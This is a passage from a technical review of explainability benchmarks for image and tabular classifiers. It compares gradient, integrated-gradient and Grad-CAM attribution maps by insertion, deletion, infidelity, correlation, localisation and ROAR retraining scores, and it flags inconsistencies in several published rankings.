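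Kowsar and colleagues used ResNet-50 and two vision transformers: ViT-Base, trained on labelled photographs, and CLIP, trained to match images with their captions. The test images were 5,000 photographs from ImageNet and ten medical collections from MedMNIST, including CT slices, retinal scans, microscope slides, skin photographs and breast ultrasound. They scored maps only for images the classifier got right. For integrated gradients, they used 50 steps and a reference input of zeros.

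### Scores on photographs

The paper's headline result is an average rank that mixes faithfulness with other properties, such as how stable a map is when the image changes slightly. The separate scores in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study* are more useful for judging faithfulness. These are the ImageNet results:

| Network | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
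|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Vanilla gradients | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.087 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.083 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.081 |
| | Random-direction variant | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.083 |
| ViT-Base | Vanilla gradients | 0.257 | 0.163 | 0.096 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.404 | 0.143 | 0.093 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.138 | 0.095 |
| | Random-direction variant | 0.240 | 0.169 | 0.094 |
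| CLIP | Vanilla gradients | 0.173 | 0.093 | 0.139 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.298 | 0.068 | 0.131 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.384 | 0.248 | 0.137 |
| | Random-direction variant | 0.165 | 0.106 | 0.142 |

Integrated gradients beat vanilla gradients on every measure and every network. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of all eleven methods but the worst deletion score. Kowsar and colleagues note the same split on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM again had the best insertion score, but its deletion score of 0.138 was twice the 0.068 of Guided IG, a variant of integrated gradients that adapts its path to the size of the gradients. The split was mildest on ViT-Base, since Grad-CAM still beat both vanilla and ordinary integrated gradients on deletion. On CLIP, as on ResNet-50, it had the worst deletion score.

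Scores vary a lot between images, with standard deviations up to about 0.25, but averages over thousands of photographs have standard errors well under 0.01. The differences in insertion scores, and most of those in deletion scores, are therefore too large to be due to chance.

The random-direction variant integrates gradients along random paths, and Kowsar and colleagues intend it as a lower bound. It still uses the model's gradients, so its ranking is not random. Vanilla gradients were only slightly better than this lower bound on insertion, and slightly worse on deletion with ResNet-50.

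Even without results for a random ranking, the gap between a method's insertion and deletion scores gives a rough check. If both tests use the same replacement value, restoring a random 30% of the pixels produces the same kind of picture as removing a random 70%, so a random ranking should score the same on both tests, on average. The further a method's insertion score is above its deletion score, the more informative its ranking is about the model. On ResNet-50 the gap is 0.47 for Grad-CAM, 0.27 for integrated gradients and 0.10 for vanilla gradients.

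### Why a coarse map can do well at insertion and badly at deletion

Suppose an image has 32 pixels in eight blocks of four. One block shows a dog's head, another shows its body, and the other six show grass. The classifier's confidence in "dog" is 1 if the head or the body is completely visible, and 0 otherwise. A coarse map ranks the four head pixels first, then the four body pixels, then the grass. A scattered map ranks one pixel from each block, then a second pixel from each, and so on, starting with the head and the body in each round.

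| | Coarse map | Scattered map |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels restored when confidence rises to 1 | 4 | 25 |
| Insertion score | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Pixels removed when confidence falls to 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Deletion score | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The coarse map scores better at insertion because the head is completed first. The same order makes it score worse at deletion, since the first four steps remove only the head and leave the body intact. Deleting pixels in the scattered map's order damages the head and body at once, but inserting them in that order leaves every block incomplete until near the end.

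Real classifiers probably behave somewhat like this. They recognise shapes and textures that extend over many pixels, so removing a few pixels from each part of an object can do more harm than cutting one solid hole. Grad-CAM also gives similar scores to everything within a large cell, so the first pixels removed include some that hardly matter. Kowsar and colleagues give a similar explanation, though they did not test it: maps that concentrate on the object restore confidence quickly, but coarse ones also include irrelevant material.

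Their own scores offer some support. SmoothGrad smooths the vanilla gradient map by averaging over noisy copies of the image. On ResNet-50, this tripled the insertion score from 0.187 to 0.564 but barely changed the deletion score (0.086 and 0.083). The same averaging raised the insertion score of integrated gradients from 0.320 to 0.501, and again deletion barely changed (0.055 and 0.058). If averaging had simply made the maps more faithful, deletion should have improved too.

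Occlusion doesn't fit so well, because it scores squares of 10 × 10 pixels yet its insertion score on ResNet-50 was only 0.248. These squares may be too small, or the top-ranked ones too far apart, to show a recognisable part of the object. A direct test would be to blur an integrated gradients map to the resolution of Grad-CAM and repeat both measurements. Until someone does this, it is unclear how much of Grad-CAM's lead at insertion comes from finding the right evidence and how much from the shape of its maps.

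### Infidelity

The third measure, infidelity, does not remove pixels in order. It subtracts random noise e from the whole input and compares the drop in output that the map predicts with the drop that occurs:

infidelity = average over e of (Σᵢ eᵢ × scoreᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − e)))²

A perfect map has an infidelity of zero. In the earlier linear example, f = 3a + b with a = 0.1 and b = 2, the output drops by 3eₐ + e_b, exactly as the signed gradient (3, 1) predicts. Gradient times input, with scores of 0.3 and 2, is off by −2.7eₐ + e_b, so for independent noise with variance σ² its infidelity is (7.29 + 1)σ² = 8.29σ². Plain gradients therefore score better on infidelity with this kind of noise, just as gradient times input scores better when features are replaced with zeros.

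Kowsar and colleagues, however, rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before computing the measures. This doesn't affect deletion and insertion, which use only the order of the scores, but infidelity depends on their size and sign. In the example, rescaling turns the gradient (3, 1) into (1, 0) and raises its infidelity from 0 to 5σ². The benchmark's infidelity scores therefore don't show how well the original maps predicted the output.

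The infidelity scores are also noisy. On ViT-Base and CLIP, guided backpropagation had the same ImageNet insertion and deletion scores as vanilla gradients. This is expected, because guided backpropagation only changes how gradients pass through ReLUs, and these transformers use a smoother function instead. Yet the two methods had infidelities of 0.143 and 0.139 on CLIP. That difference must come from the random noise, and it is half as large as the whole spread between vanilla gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. On the 156 breast ultrasound images, also with CLIP, the two infidelities were 0.175 and 0.246. The infidelity column should carry very little weight in a comparison of the methods.

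### CLIP and medical images

The gap between insertion and deletion scores shows how much the ranking of the methods depends on the model and the images. The medical figures below are averages over the ten collections, calculated from the scores in the supplement.

| Insertion minus deletion | Vanilla gradients | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
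| ViT-Base, ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-50, medical | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| ViT-Base, medical | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| CLIP, medical | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Grad-CAM led clearly on photographs with the two supervised networks. Integrated gradients led with CLIP and on medical images with ResNet-50, and fell far behind only on those photographs. With ResNet-50, they had a better insertion score than Grad-CAM on eight of the ten medical collections and a better deletion score on seven.

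The change is clearest on the three collections of CT slices, where the classifier names the organ. With ResNet-50, integrated gradients averaged 0.485 on insertion and 0.205 on deletion. Grad-CAM averaged 0.341 and 0.363, so its ranking was about as informative as a random one. Kowsar and colleagues note that ImageNet objects usually occupy one compact area, which suits a coarse map, while the signs of disease in medical images are often diffuse. They also suggest that the last layer of ResNet-50 separates classes better in some kinds of image than in others. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't distinguish between them.

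Grad-CAM's usual pattern reversed on breast ultrasound with ResNet-50, where it had the lowest insertion score of the eleven methods (0.474) and the best deletion score (0.411). Most of the other methods scored above 0.7 on both tests, which suggests that the classifier stayed confident however little of the image it received.

Several of the medical results deserve caution. According to the supplement, ResNet-50 assigned practically all images to a single class in two collections, one of retinal photographs and one of kidney tissue, which leaves little for an attribution map to explain. With CLIP, the insertion and deletion scores of all three methods stayed below 0.15 on the CT slices and were nearly identical. A simple average over ten collections also gives 156 ultrasound images as much influence as 5,000 CT slices.

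Kowsar and colleagues attribute the difference between ViT-Base and CLIP mainly to training. CLIP was trained to match images with text rather than to separate classes, so its gradients may carry less information about a class. They argue that the comparison is fair because both networks use the same architecture with 32 × 32 pixel patches. But the ViT-Base weights listed in the supplement are for a version with 16 × 16 patches. If they used that version, Grad-CAM would have a grid of 14 × 14 cells on ViT-Base and only 7 × 7 on CLIP, which could partly explain its weaker result on CLIP.

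### Errors in the average ranks

The main paper recommends methods by their average rank over six measures: insertion, deletion, infidelity, sensitivity, PIC and AIC. Sensitivity measures how much slight noise in the image changes the map. As the top-ranked regions of a blurred image are restored, PIC tracks the model's confidence and AIC records whether its classification is correct. Yet the PIC and AIC columns are identical in every table of the supplement, so whatever the cause, the average counts one score twice.

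The paper also reports two different average ranks for Grad-CAM on ViT-Base with ImageNet, 3.33 in the text and 2.17 in the main table. The scores in the supplement support 3.33. Grad-CAM came first on insertion, PIC and AIC, fourth on deletion, tied for fourth to sixth on infidelity (counted as fifth) and eighth on sensitivity. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 5 + 8) / 6 = 3.33.

| Average rank of Grad-CAM | Main table | Supplement |
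|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet | 2.17 | 3.33 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.67 | 4.50 |
| ResNet-50, CT | 7.78 | 8.11 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 6.17 | 3.67 |

The sharp drop from photographs to CT with ResNet-50 remains after the correction but is smaller. The CLIP result does not hold, because on photographs Grad-CAM ranks behind both vanilla and integrated gradients in the main table but ahead of both in the supplement. The paper recommends SmoothGrad for photographs with CLIP based on an average rank of 2.83, but in the supplement its average rank is 5.50, behind four other methods. The individual insertion and deletion scores are a better guide than the paper's recommendations.

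### Two earlier benchmarks

Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found the same split in *M4*, a benchmark that covers Grad-CAM and integrated gradients but not the other two methods. They also used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and they included a random ranking. One of their measures is the average fall in confidence as the highest-scored parts disappear first, which is the deletion test with the sign reversed. Another subtracts the fall that occurs when the lowest-scored parts disappear first. Removing the lowest-scored parts first is the insertion test run backwards, so this difference corresponds to the gap used above. For ResNet-50, the middle column follows from the two published figures:

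| | Fall, highest scores first | Fall, lowest scores first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.599 | 0.591 | 0.008 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.709 | 0.332 | 0.377 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.204 | 0.424 |

The difference for the random ranking is close to zero, as it should be. When the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, Grad-CAM beat random by only 0.029, compared with 0.110 for integrated gradients. Grad-CAM was much better at identifying parts that the model could do without. It might therefore suit someone who wants to know which regions are safe to ignore, while integrated gradients might suit someone looking for the few pixels whose removal would change the answer.

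Li and colleagues then standardised five measures and added them up. Integrated gradients scored better than Grad-CAM on four of the five convolutional networks, all but ResNet-50. The total is hard to interpret because one of the five measures is a map's similarity to the average map over several networks, and a method that ignored the network would get a perfect score on it.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that ranks 17 methods, including all four compared here, on 11 measures of faithfulness. The images are ImageNet photographs, retinal scans and aerial photographs, and the classifiers are ResNet-50, another convolutional network and a vision transformer. LATEC scores only 50 images per combination of dataset and network, but it uses many more measures than the other two benchmarks.

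| Rank among 17 methods | Mean of 11 measures | Deletion | Insertion | IROF | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 7.1 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 12 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Vanilla gradients | 10.7 | 9 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Gradient times input has the best mean rank of the four, but its lead over integrated gradients and Grad-CAM is tiny compared with how much each method's rank varies across measures (a standard deviation of three or four places). Only vanilla gradients differ clearly from the rest, with the worst mean rank.

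The last two columns are variants of the deletion test. IROF removes whole segments of the image, such as a patch of sky, instead of single pixels. ROAD fills each removed pixel with a slightly noisy value interpolated from its neighbours. Grad-CAM ranks last of the four on ordinary deletion but first on ROAD, while gradient times input falls from second to last. The way the gaps are filled probably explains much of this. Interpolation can almost restore a single missing pixel but not the middle of a large hole, so removing the pixels highlighted by a scattered map does little damage. Removing regions does not always help Grad-CAM. On a third variant, which replaces square patches with random values, it ranked tenth, behind integrated gradients and gradient times input.

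Grad-CAM's eleventh place on insertion seems to contradict Kowsar and colleagues, who found it best on two of three networks. This may be partly because the two benchmarks measure different things. Klein and colleagues describe their insertion score as a correlation between the attribution values and the changes in the prediction, not as the area under the confidence curve.

They also tested whether the 11 measures agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would, for each of the nine combinations of dataset and network. At a significance level of 10%, the measures agreed better than chance in six combinations for vanilla gradients, five for Grad-CAM, three for integrated gradients and two for gradient times input. For the two methods with the best mean ranks, then, a different measure can easily produce a different winner.

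Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients, which is not one of the four methods compared here. It averages integrated gradients over many reference inputs taken from the data, which avoids having to choose a single reference. That choice was the least settled part of integrated gradients. Expected gradients had a mean rank of 5.9, and it came first on insertion and fourth on deletion.

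## Correlation scores on eight vision architectures

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores in an attribution map. Correlation measures also use the size of the scores. If one set of pixels has a much higher total score than another, removing it should lower the output by much more. Nishankar and colleagues applied two such measures to 13 attribution methods, including all four compared here, on eight image classifiers. They explained the predicted class for 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines.

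One of the classifiers is ResNet-50, and the other seven use attention. ViT-B/16, the standard vision transformer, lets every patch attend to every other patch. Swin-B restricts attention to small windows, and PVT-v2 lets patches attend to a lower-resolution copy of the others. MaxViT-S combines attention within local blocks with attention over a sparse grid across the image, and MobileViT-v2 mixes attention with convolution. EfficientViT-B1 and B2 use linear attention, which replaces the softmax step with a formula that needs less computation. The networks have from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so differences in their scores may come from size as well as architecture.

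### The two measures

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed faithfulness correlation. For one image, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a random set of pixels of a fixed size.
2. Replace these pixels with a reference value and record how much the output drops.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the same pixels.
4. Repeat this with other random sets, then compute the correlation between the drops and the sums.

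The result is 1 if the drops rise in exact proportion to the sums and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. It is negative if removing sets with higher scores tends to lower the output less. Ancona and colleagues used the same calculation for sensitivity-n but repeated it for many set sizes.

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) introduced faithfulness estimate, which correlates each feature's score with the drop in the predicted class's probability when that feature is removed. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so Nishankar and colleagues occluded 448 at a time, which gives 112 groups. Quantus, the software library they used, sorts the pixels by score before grouping them, so the first group contains the 448 highest-scoring pixels and the last group the 448 lowest. Faithfulness correlation uses random sets instead.

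Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a faithfulness measure by three choices: which altered inputs to use, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Many measures combine them by averaging, and others by correlation. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every score in a map doesn't affect it, while infidelity would penalise the change. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, so there is no reason to expect correlation scores to reproduce the rankings from deletion and insertion.

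### Faithfulness correlation could not separate the methods

On ResNet-50, faithfulness correlation was −0.006 for vanilla gradients, 0.005 for integrated gradients, 0.012 for gradient times input and 0.016 for Grad-CAM. Across all methods and networks, the averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the 11 methods that run on all eight networks and used a Friedman test to check whether some consistently ranked higher than others. The p-value was 0.57, so the rankings were no more consistent than expected by chance.

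The settings explain much of this result. Nishankar and colleagues used 20 random sets of 224 pixels per image. If the drops and the sums were unrelated, a correlation over 20 sets would vary with a standard deviation of about 1/√19 = 0.23. They report standard deviations across images between 0.22 and 0.25, so the score for a single image is about as variable as pure noise. Quantus defaults to 100 sets, which would reduce the noise to about 0.10, but Nishankar and colleagues used fewer to keep the computation manageable. Bhatt and colleagues had already warned that sampling only some of the possible sets may give an inaccurate estimate.

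Each set also changes only about 0.45% of the pixels, scattered over the whole image. A 32 × 32 cell of a Grad-CAM map loses four or five pixels on average, whichever set is drawn, so the sums differ little from set to set. The drops probably differ little too, because the pixels around each gap remain. Removing whole patches would make the sets differ more, since some would cover the object and others the background.

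Noise does not fully explain the scores. Averaging over 1,000 independent images should reduce it to about 0.007, but more than half of the 90 published averages are more than 0.015 from zero. This may be because images share some of their errors, which could happen if the single random seed selected the same pixels in each image. Repeating the experiment with other seeds would help show whether the small differences are meaningful. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings and leave other set sizes and numbers of runs to future work.

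### Faithfulness estimates change sign between networks

The estimates vary more:

| Network | Vanilla gradients | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.138 | −0.001 | 0.035 | 0.229 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.050 | −0.083 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| Swin-B | 0.159 | 0.053 | 0.079 | 0.052 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.228 | 0.138 | 0.213 | −0.005 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.307 | 0.086 | −0.056 | −0.093 |
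| MobileViT-v2 | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.011 | −0.005 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.114 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.149 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.156 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.114 |
| Average | 0.137 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.057 |

Vanilla gradients score highest on five of the eight networks and have the best average, although they trailed integrated gradients in the three-network benchmark of Kowsar and colleagues and ranked last of the four methods in LATEC. Grad-CAM scores highest on ResNet-50 but lowest on MaxViT-S, where its score is negative. Each of the other three methods also has at least one negative score.

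The Friedman test gave p = 0.011 for the faithfulness estimate, or 0.055 after correction for the five measures that Nishankar and colleagues tested. They call this inconclusive, since eight networks give the test little power. The test also does not measure how reliable the differences within a single network are. A method that was clearly best on four networks and clearly worst on the other four would have a middling average rank. Grad-CAM's lead on ResNet-50 may therefore well be real, but it is not enough to conclude that Grad-CAM is better in general.

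The negative values may partly result from the smoothness of the maps. SmoothGrad, the smoothed version of vanilla gradients, scored −0.328 on MaxViT-S and −0.269 on PVT-v2, while vanilla gradients scored 0.307 and 0.228. In a smooth map, the 448 highest-scored pixels tend to form a compact patch, and losing one small patch may affect a network less than losing 448 scattered pixels. If so, removing the highest-scored group would produce a small drop even when it covers important evidence. Nishankar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

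### What discarding the signs does

Before computing the measures, Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every score and rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. The rescaling doesn't change the correlation, because it multiplies every score in a map by the same factor and shifts it by the same constant, and all the sets are the same size.

Taking absolute values is a different matter. Suppose the output is f = 5 + 4a + b − c − 4d, and all four features equal 1. Gradient times input gives the scores 4, 1, −1 and −4, which are exactly the drops when zero replaces each feature in turn. Faithfulness correlation with sets of two features then uses these numbers:

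| Features replaced with zero | Drop in output | Sum of signed scores | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| a and c | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| a and d | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| b and c | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| b and d | −3 | −3 | 5 |
| c and d | −5 | −5 | 5 |

The correlation is 1 with signed scores and 0 with absolute scores. Absolute scores still show which features have a large effect, but not whether they support the class or count against it. The same problem affects the faithfulness estimate, because pixels with strong positive and strong negative scores end up in the same groups and their effects partly cancel out.

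Taking absolute values removes information from gradient times input and integrated gradients, but not from the other two methods, because vanilla gradients are already absolute values and Grad-CAM has no negative scores. The low estimates for gradient times input and integrated gradients may therefore be due more to this step than to the methods themselves. The step could also explain why vanilla gradients score higher than both. Repeating the measurement with the original signs would test this.

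Nishankar and colleagues also do not state which replacement value they used. Black is not zero under their image scaling, so using it would further disadvantage gradient times input.

### Localisation

Nishankar and colleagues also measured how well each map located the object. This differs from faithfulness, because a classifier may rely on the background. Their first measure, the Pointing Game, counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the object's bounding box. The boxes are large and usually central, so a random pixel falls inside 61% of the time. Their second measure is the share of a map's total score that lies within the object's exact outline, which is 0.18 for a random map.

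| Network | In box: vanilla gradients | In box: Grad-CAM | In outline: vanilla gradients | In outline: Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
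| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Grad-CAM has the best Pointing Game score of the four methods on six networks, including a perfect 1.00 on three. When exact object outlines are used instead of bounding boxes, those three scores fall to between 0.51 and 0.60, so up to half of the map's total lies outside the object. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's dominance was largely an artefact of the bounding boxes. They base this on its comparison with VarGrad, which scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies when noise is added to the image. VarGrad ties with or beats Grad-CAM on five networks. However, Grad-CAM still leads vanilla gradients and gradient times input on the same six networks, though mostly by less. They did not compute the outline measure for integrated gradients.

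On the two networks with linear attention, Grad-CAM scores lower than the other three methods, and on EfficientViT-B2 its highest score lands in the box less often than a random pixel would. Integrated gradients score 0.90 on both. Resolution is not the cause, since Grad-CAM's grid has as many cells on EfficientViT as on Swin-B. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention flattens the final feature maps by letting every position draw on the whole image. On 20 images, the relative variation across positions was 0.29, compared with 0.56 for Swin-B. This is consistent with the earlier warning that a Grad-CAM cell may not correspond to the part of the image beneath it when attention mixes distant patches.

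Grad-CAM's faithfulness estimates do not follow its localisation scores. On MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2, where it always hit the box, the estimates were slightly negative. On the two EfficientViT networks, where it located the object worst, they were 0.149 and 0.114, its best results after ResNet-50. The estimates are too uncertain to show that maps which miss the object are more faithful, but they do not support using localisation as a substitute for measuring faithfulness. Nishankar and colleagues nevertheless recommend relying more on localisation because faithfulness correlation did so poorly. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies here too, because an outline is a human label.

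The same distinction matters for the paper's main claim, that rankings of methods transfer poorly between architectures. The average rank correlation between pairs of networks was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.48. This figure comes from the Pointing Game. The equivalent for the faithfulness measures follows from the published Friedman statistics χ², since for k methods and N networks

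average rank correlation = (χ² / (k − 1) − 1) / (N − 1)

With 11 methods and 8 networks, the Pointing Game's χ² of 34.6 gives an average rank correlation of 0.35 between networks, which matches the published value. The same calculation gives 0.18 for faithfulness estimate (χ² = 22.9) and −0.02 for faithfulness correlation (χ² = 8.6). Faithfulness rankings were therefore even less consistent across networks than localisation rankings, though noise in the measures would also lower these figures.

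### Small gaps on tabular data

In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) compare attribution methods on tabular data, mostly about credit, income, health and criminal justice. They test vanilla gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but not Grad-CAM, which needs feature maps. Their main measure is the prediction gap on important features (PGI), where higher is better. To compute it, they add small random noise to the k highest-scored features, average the absolute change in the predicted probability, and combine the results over all values of k.

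The project also has an online leaderboard, OpenXAI, whose scores differ from those in the paper. These are the PGI scores for small neural networks:

| Dataset | Leaderboard: vanilla | Leaderboard: integrated | Leaderboard: times input | Paper: vanilla | Paper: integrated | Paper: times input | Paper: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.030 |
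| HELOC (home loans) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.079 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Adult Income | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.230 | 0.233 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| Synthetic | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.116 | 0.102 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| COMPAS (bail) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.035 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.063 | 0.026 |

On the leaderboard, most gaps are small, and gradient times input is level or slightly ahead everywhere except on Adult Income, where it scores twice as high as the other two. In the paper, the order is reversed on four of the six datasets, and on Adult Income gradient times input is no better than a random ranking. The scores also differ greatly in size between the two sources, which suggests that the experiments used different perturbations or trained networks. The leaderboard may also contain copying errors. For logistic regression,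 the gradient times input scores for German Credit and the synthetic data are identical to three decimals on all eight measures.

Vanilla and integrated gradients nearly tie in the paper because Agarwal and colleagues ran integrated gradients without multiplying by the difference between the input and the reference input. This leaves the average gradient along the path, which on a nearly linear model is almost the same as the gradient at the input. The scores are therefore weak evidence about integrated gradients as Sundararajan and colleagues define them.

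Like infidelity in the earlier linear example, the paper's version of PGI favours plain gradients by design, because it adds noise of the same typical size to every continuous feature instead of setting features to zero.

A second test in the paper has a stronger form of the same bias. For logistic regression, Agarwal and colleagues treat the model's coefficients as the correct explanation and measure how closely each map agrees with them. The gradient of such a model is its coefficients, all multiplied by the same positive number, so vanilla gradients get a perfect or nearly perfect score on every dataset. On HELOC, gradient times input scores only 0.205 for picking the same top features as the coefficients, even though its attributions for a linear model are exactly what each feature adds to the logit.

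## Retraining the model and randomising its weights

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues trained a new model on the altered images so that unfamiliar inputs would not distort the removal test. They called the test ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Another test from the same year keeps the images unchanged and randomises the model's weights to see whether the map changes.

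### ROAR

The test has three steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the highest-scored 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy in the new classifier indicates a better map. Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds), and trained five networks for each method and fraction of pixels removed. With a random 90% of the pixels removed, the original ImageNet network was right 0.5% of the time, but a retrained one reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact images. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered images, not from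 lost information.

These are the accuracies after retraining, in percent:

| Pixels removed | ImageNet, 10% | ImageNet, 50% | ImageNet, 90% | Food-101, 90% | Birdsnap, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 72.7 | 69.1 | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 72.9 | 71.6 | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradients | 72.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
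| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.4 | 41.6 | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 69.2 | 39.2 | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

Gradients and integrated gradients did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every fraction, and integrated gradients did worst. Hooker and colleagues did not test gradient times input or Grad-CAM.

The result for gradients comes with a catch, because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed scores instead of the usual absolute values. A signed ranking removes the pixels with large positive derivatives first and those with large negative derivatives last, although both kinds have a strong effect on the output. The paper also reports the reverse experiment, which keeps the highest-scored pixels, so we can compare the two ends of the ranking:

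| Accuracy with a tenth of the pixels left | Random tenth | Highest-scored tenth | Lowest-scored tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, gradients | 63.5 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| ImageNet, integrated gradients | 63.5 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Food-101, gradients | 68.4 | 78.8 | 78.4 |
| Food-101, integrated gradients | 68.4 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Birdsnap, gradients | 38.1 | 57.5 | 56.1 |
| Birdsnap, integrated gradients | 38.1 | 62.6 | 60.3 |

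The lowest-scored tenth was almost as useful as the highest-scored tenth, and both were better than a random tenth. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, both methods did slightly better than random. So in ROAR, the usual, unsigned vanilla gradients are barely better than chance, rather than worse.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both start from the gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages these gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. Suppose one pixel has the gradients 3, −3, 2 and −2 on four noisy copies, and another has 0.5 on all four. SmoothGrad scores them 0 and 0.5, SmoothGrad-Squared 6.5 and 0.25, and VarGrad 6.5 and 0. The average square is the variance plus the square of the average, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give nearly the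 same score when the average gradient is small.

Hooker and colleagues could not explain why this works so well. Averaging alone left SmoothGrad worse than random on these datasets, and squaring alone brought only a small gain. They noticed that both successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, whereas the others removed scattered pixels.

Grad-CAM also marks compact areas, and it did well when other researchers ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that it was among the best of eight methods and that integrated gradients did poorly. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy with integrated gradients did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed, while Grad-CAM slightly beat InputIBA, a method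 with much finer maps. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, and the gap closed when they smoothed the InputIBA maps. At least part of Grad-CAM's lead over finer maps may therefore come from its smoothness.

### What retraining measures

A retrained model may use different evidence from the original. The horse classifier, for example, relied on a source tag, so an accurate map ranks the tag first. If the tags are removed, a new classifier can learn to recognise the horses themselves. Its accuracy then barely falls, and the accurate map gets a bad score.

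An experiment that Hooker and colleagues offer in support of ROAR illustrates the same problem. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, fitted a linear model, and removed the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but held with retraining until those 12 features were gone. They conclude that only ROAR showed this ranking to be the worst possible.

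But a linear model's output cannot change when a feature with zero weight is removed, so the fall shows that the original model did use some of the 12. All 16 features contained a shared random disturbance, and the model could use the uninformative ones to estimate it and subtract it from the rest. ROAR measures how well a ranking locates the information in the data. This ranking did that badly, but it could still be faithful, because faithfulness concerns how well it describes the model.

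Redundancy causes a related problem. If several groups of pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until the last group is removed, however well the map ranked them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and measure accuracy after removing different fractions of the pixels, hoping to catch the point where it drops. That helps only if the map ranks all the redundant groups highly, and a faithful map should not do this if the original model used just one of them.

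#### Holes that reveal the class

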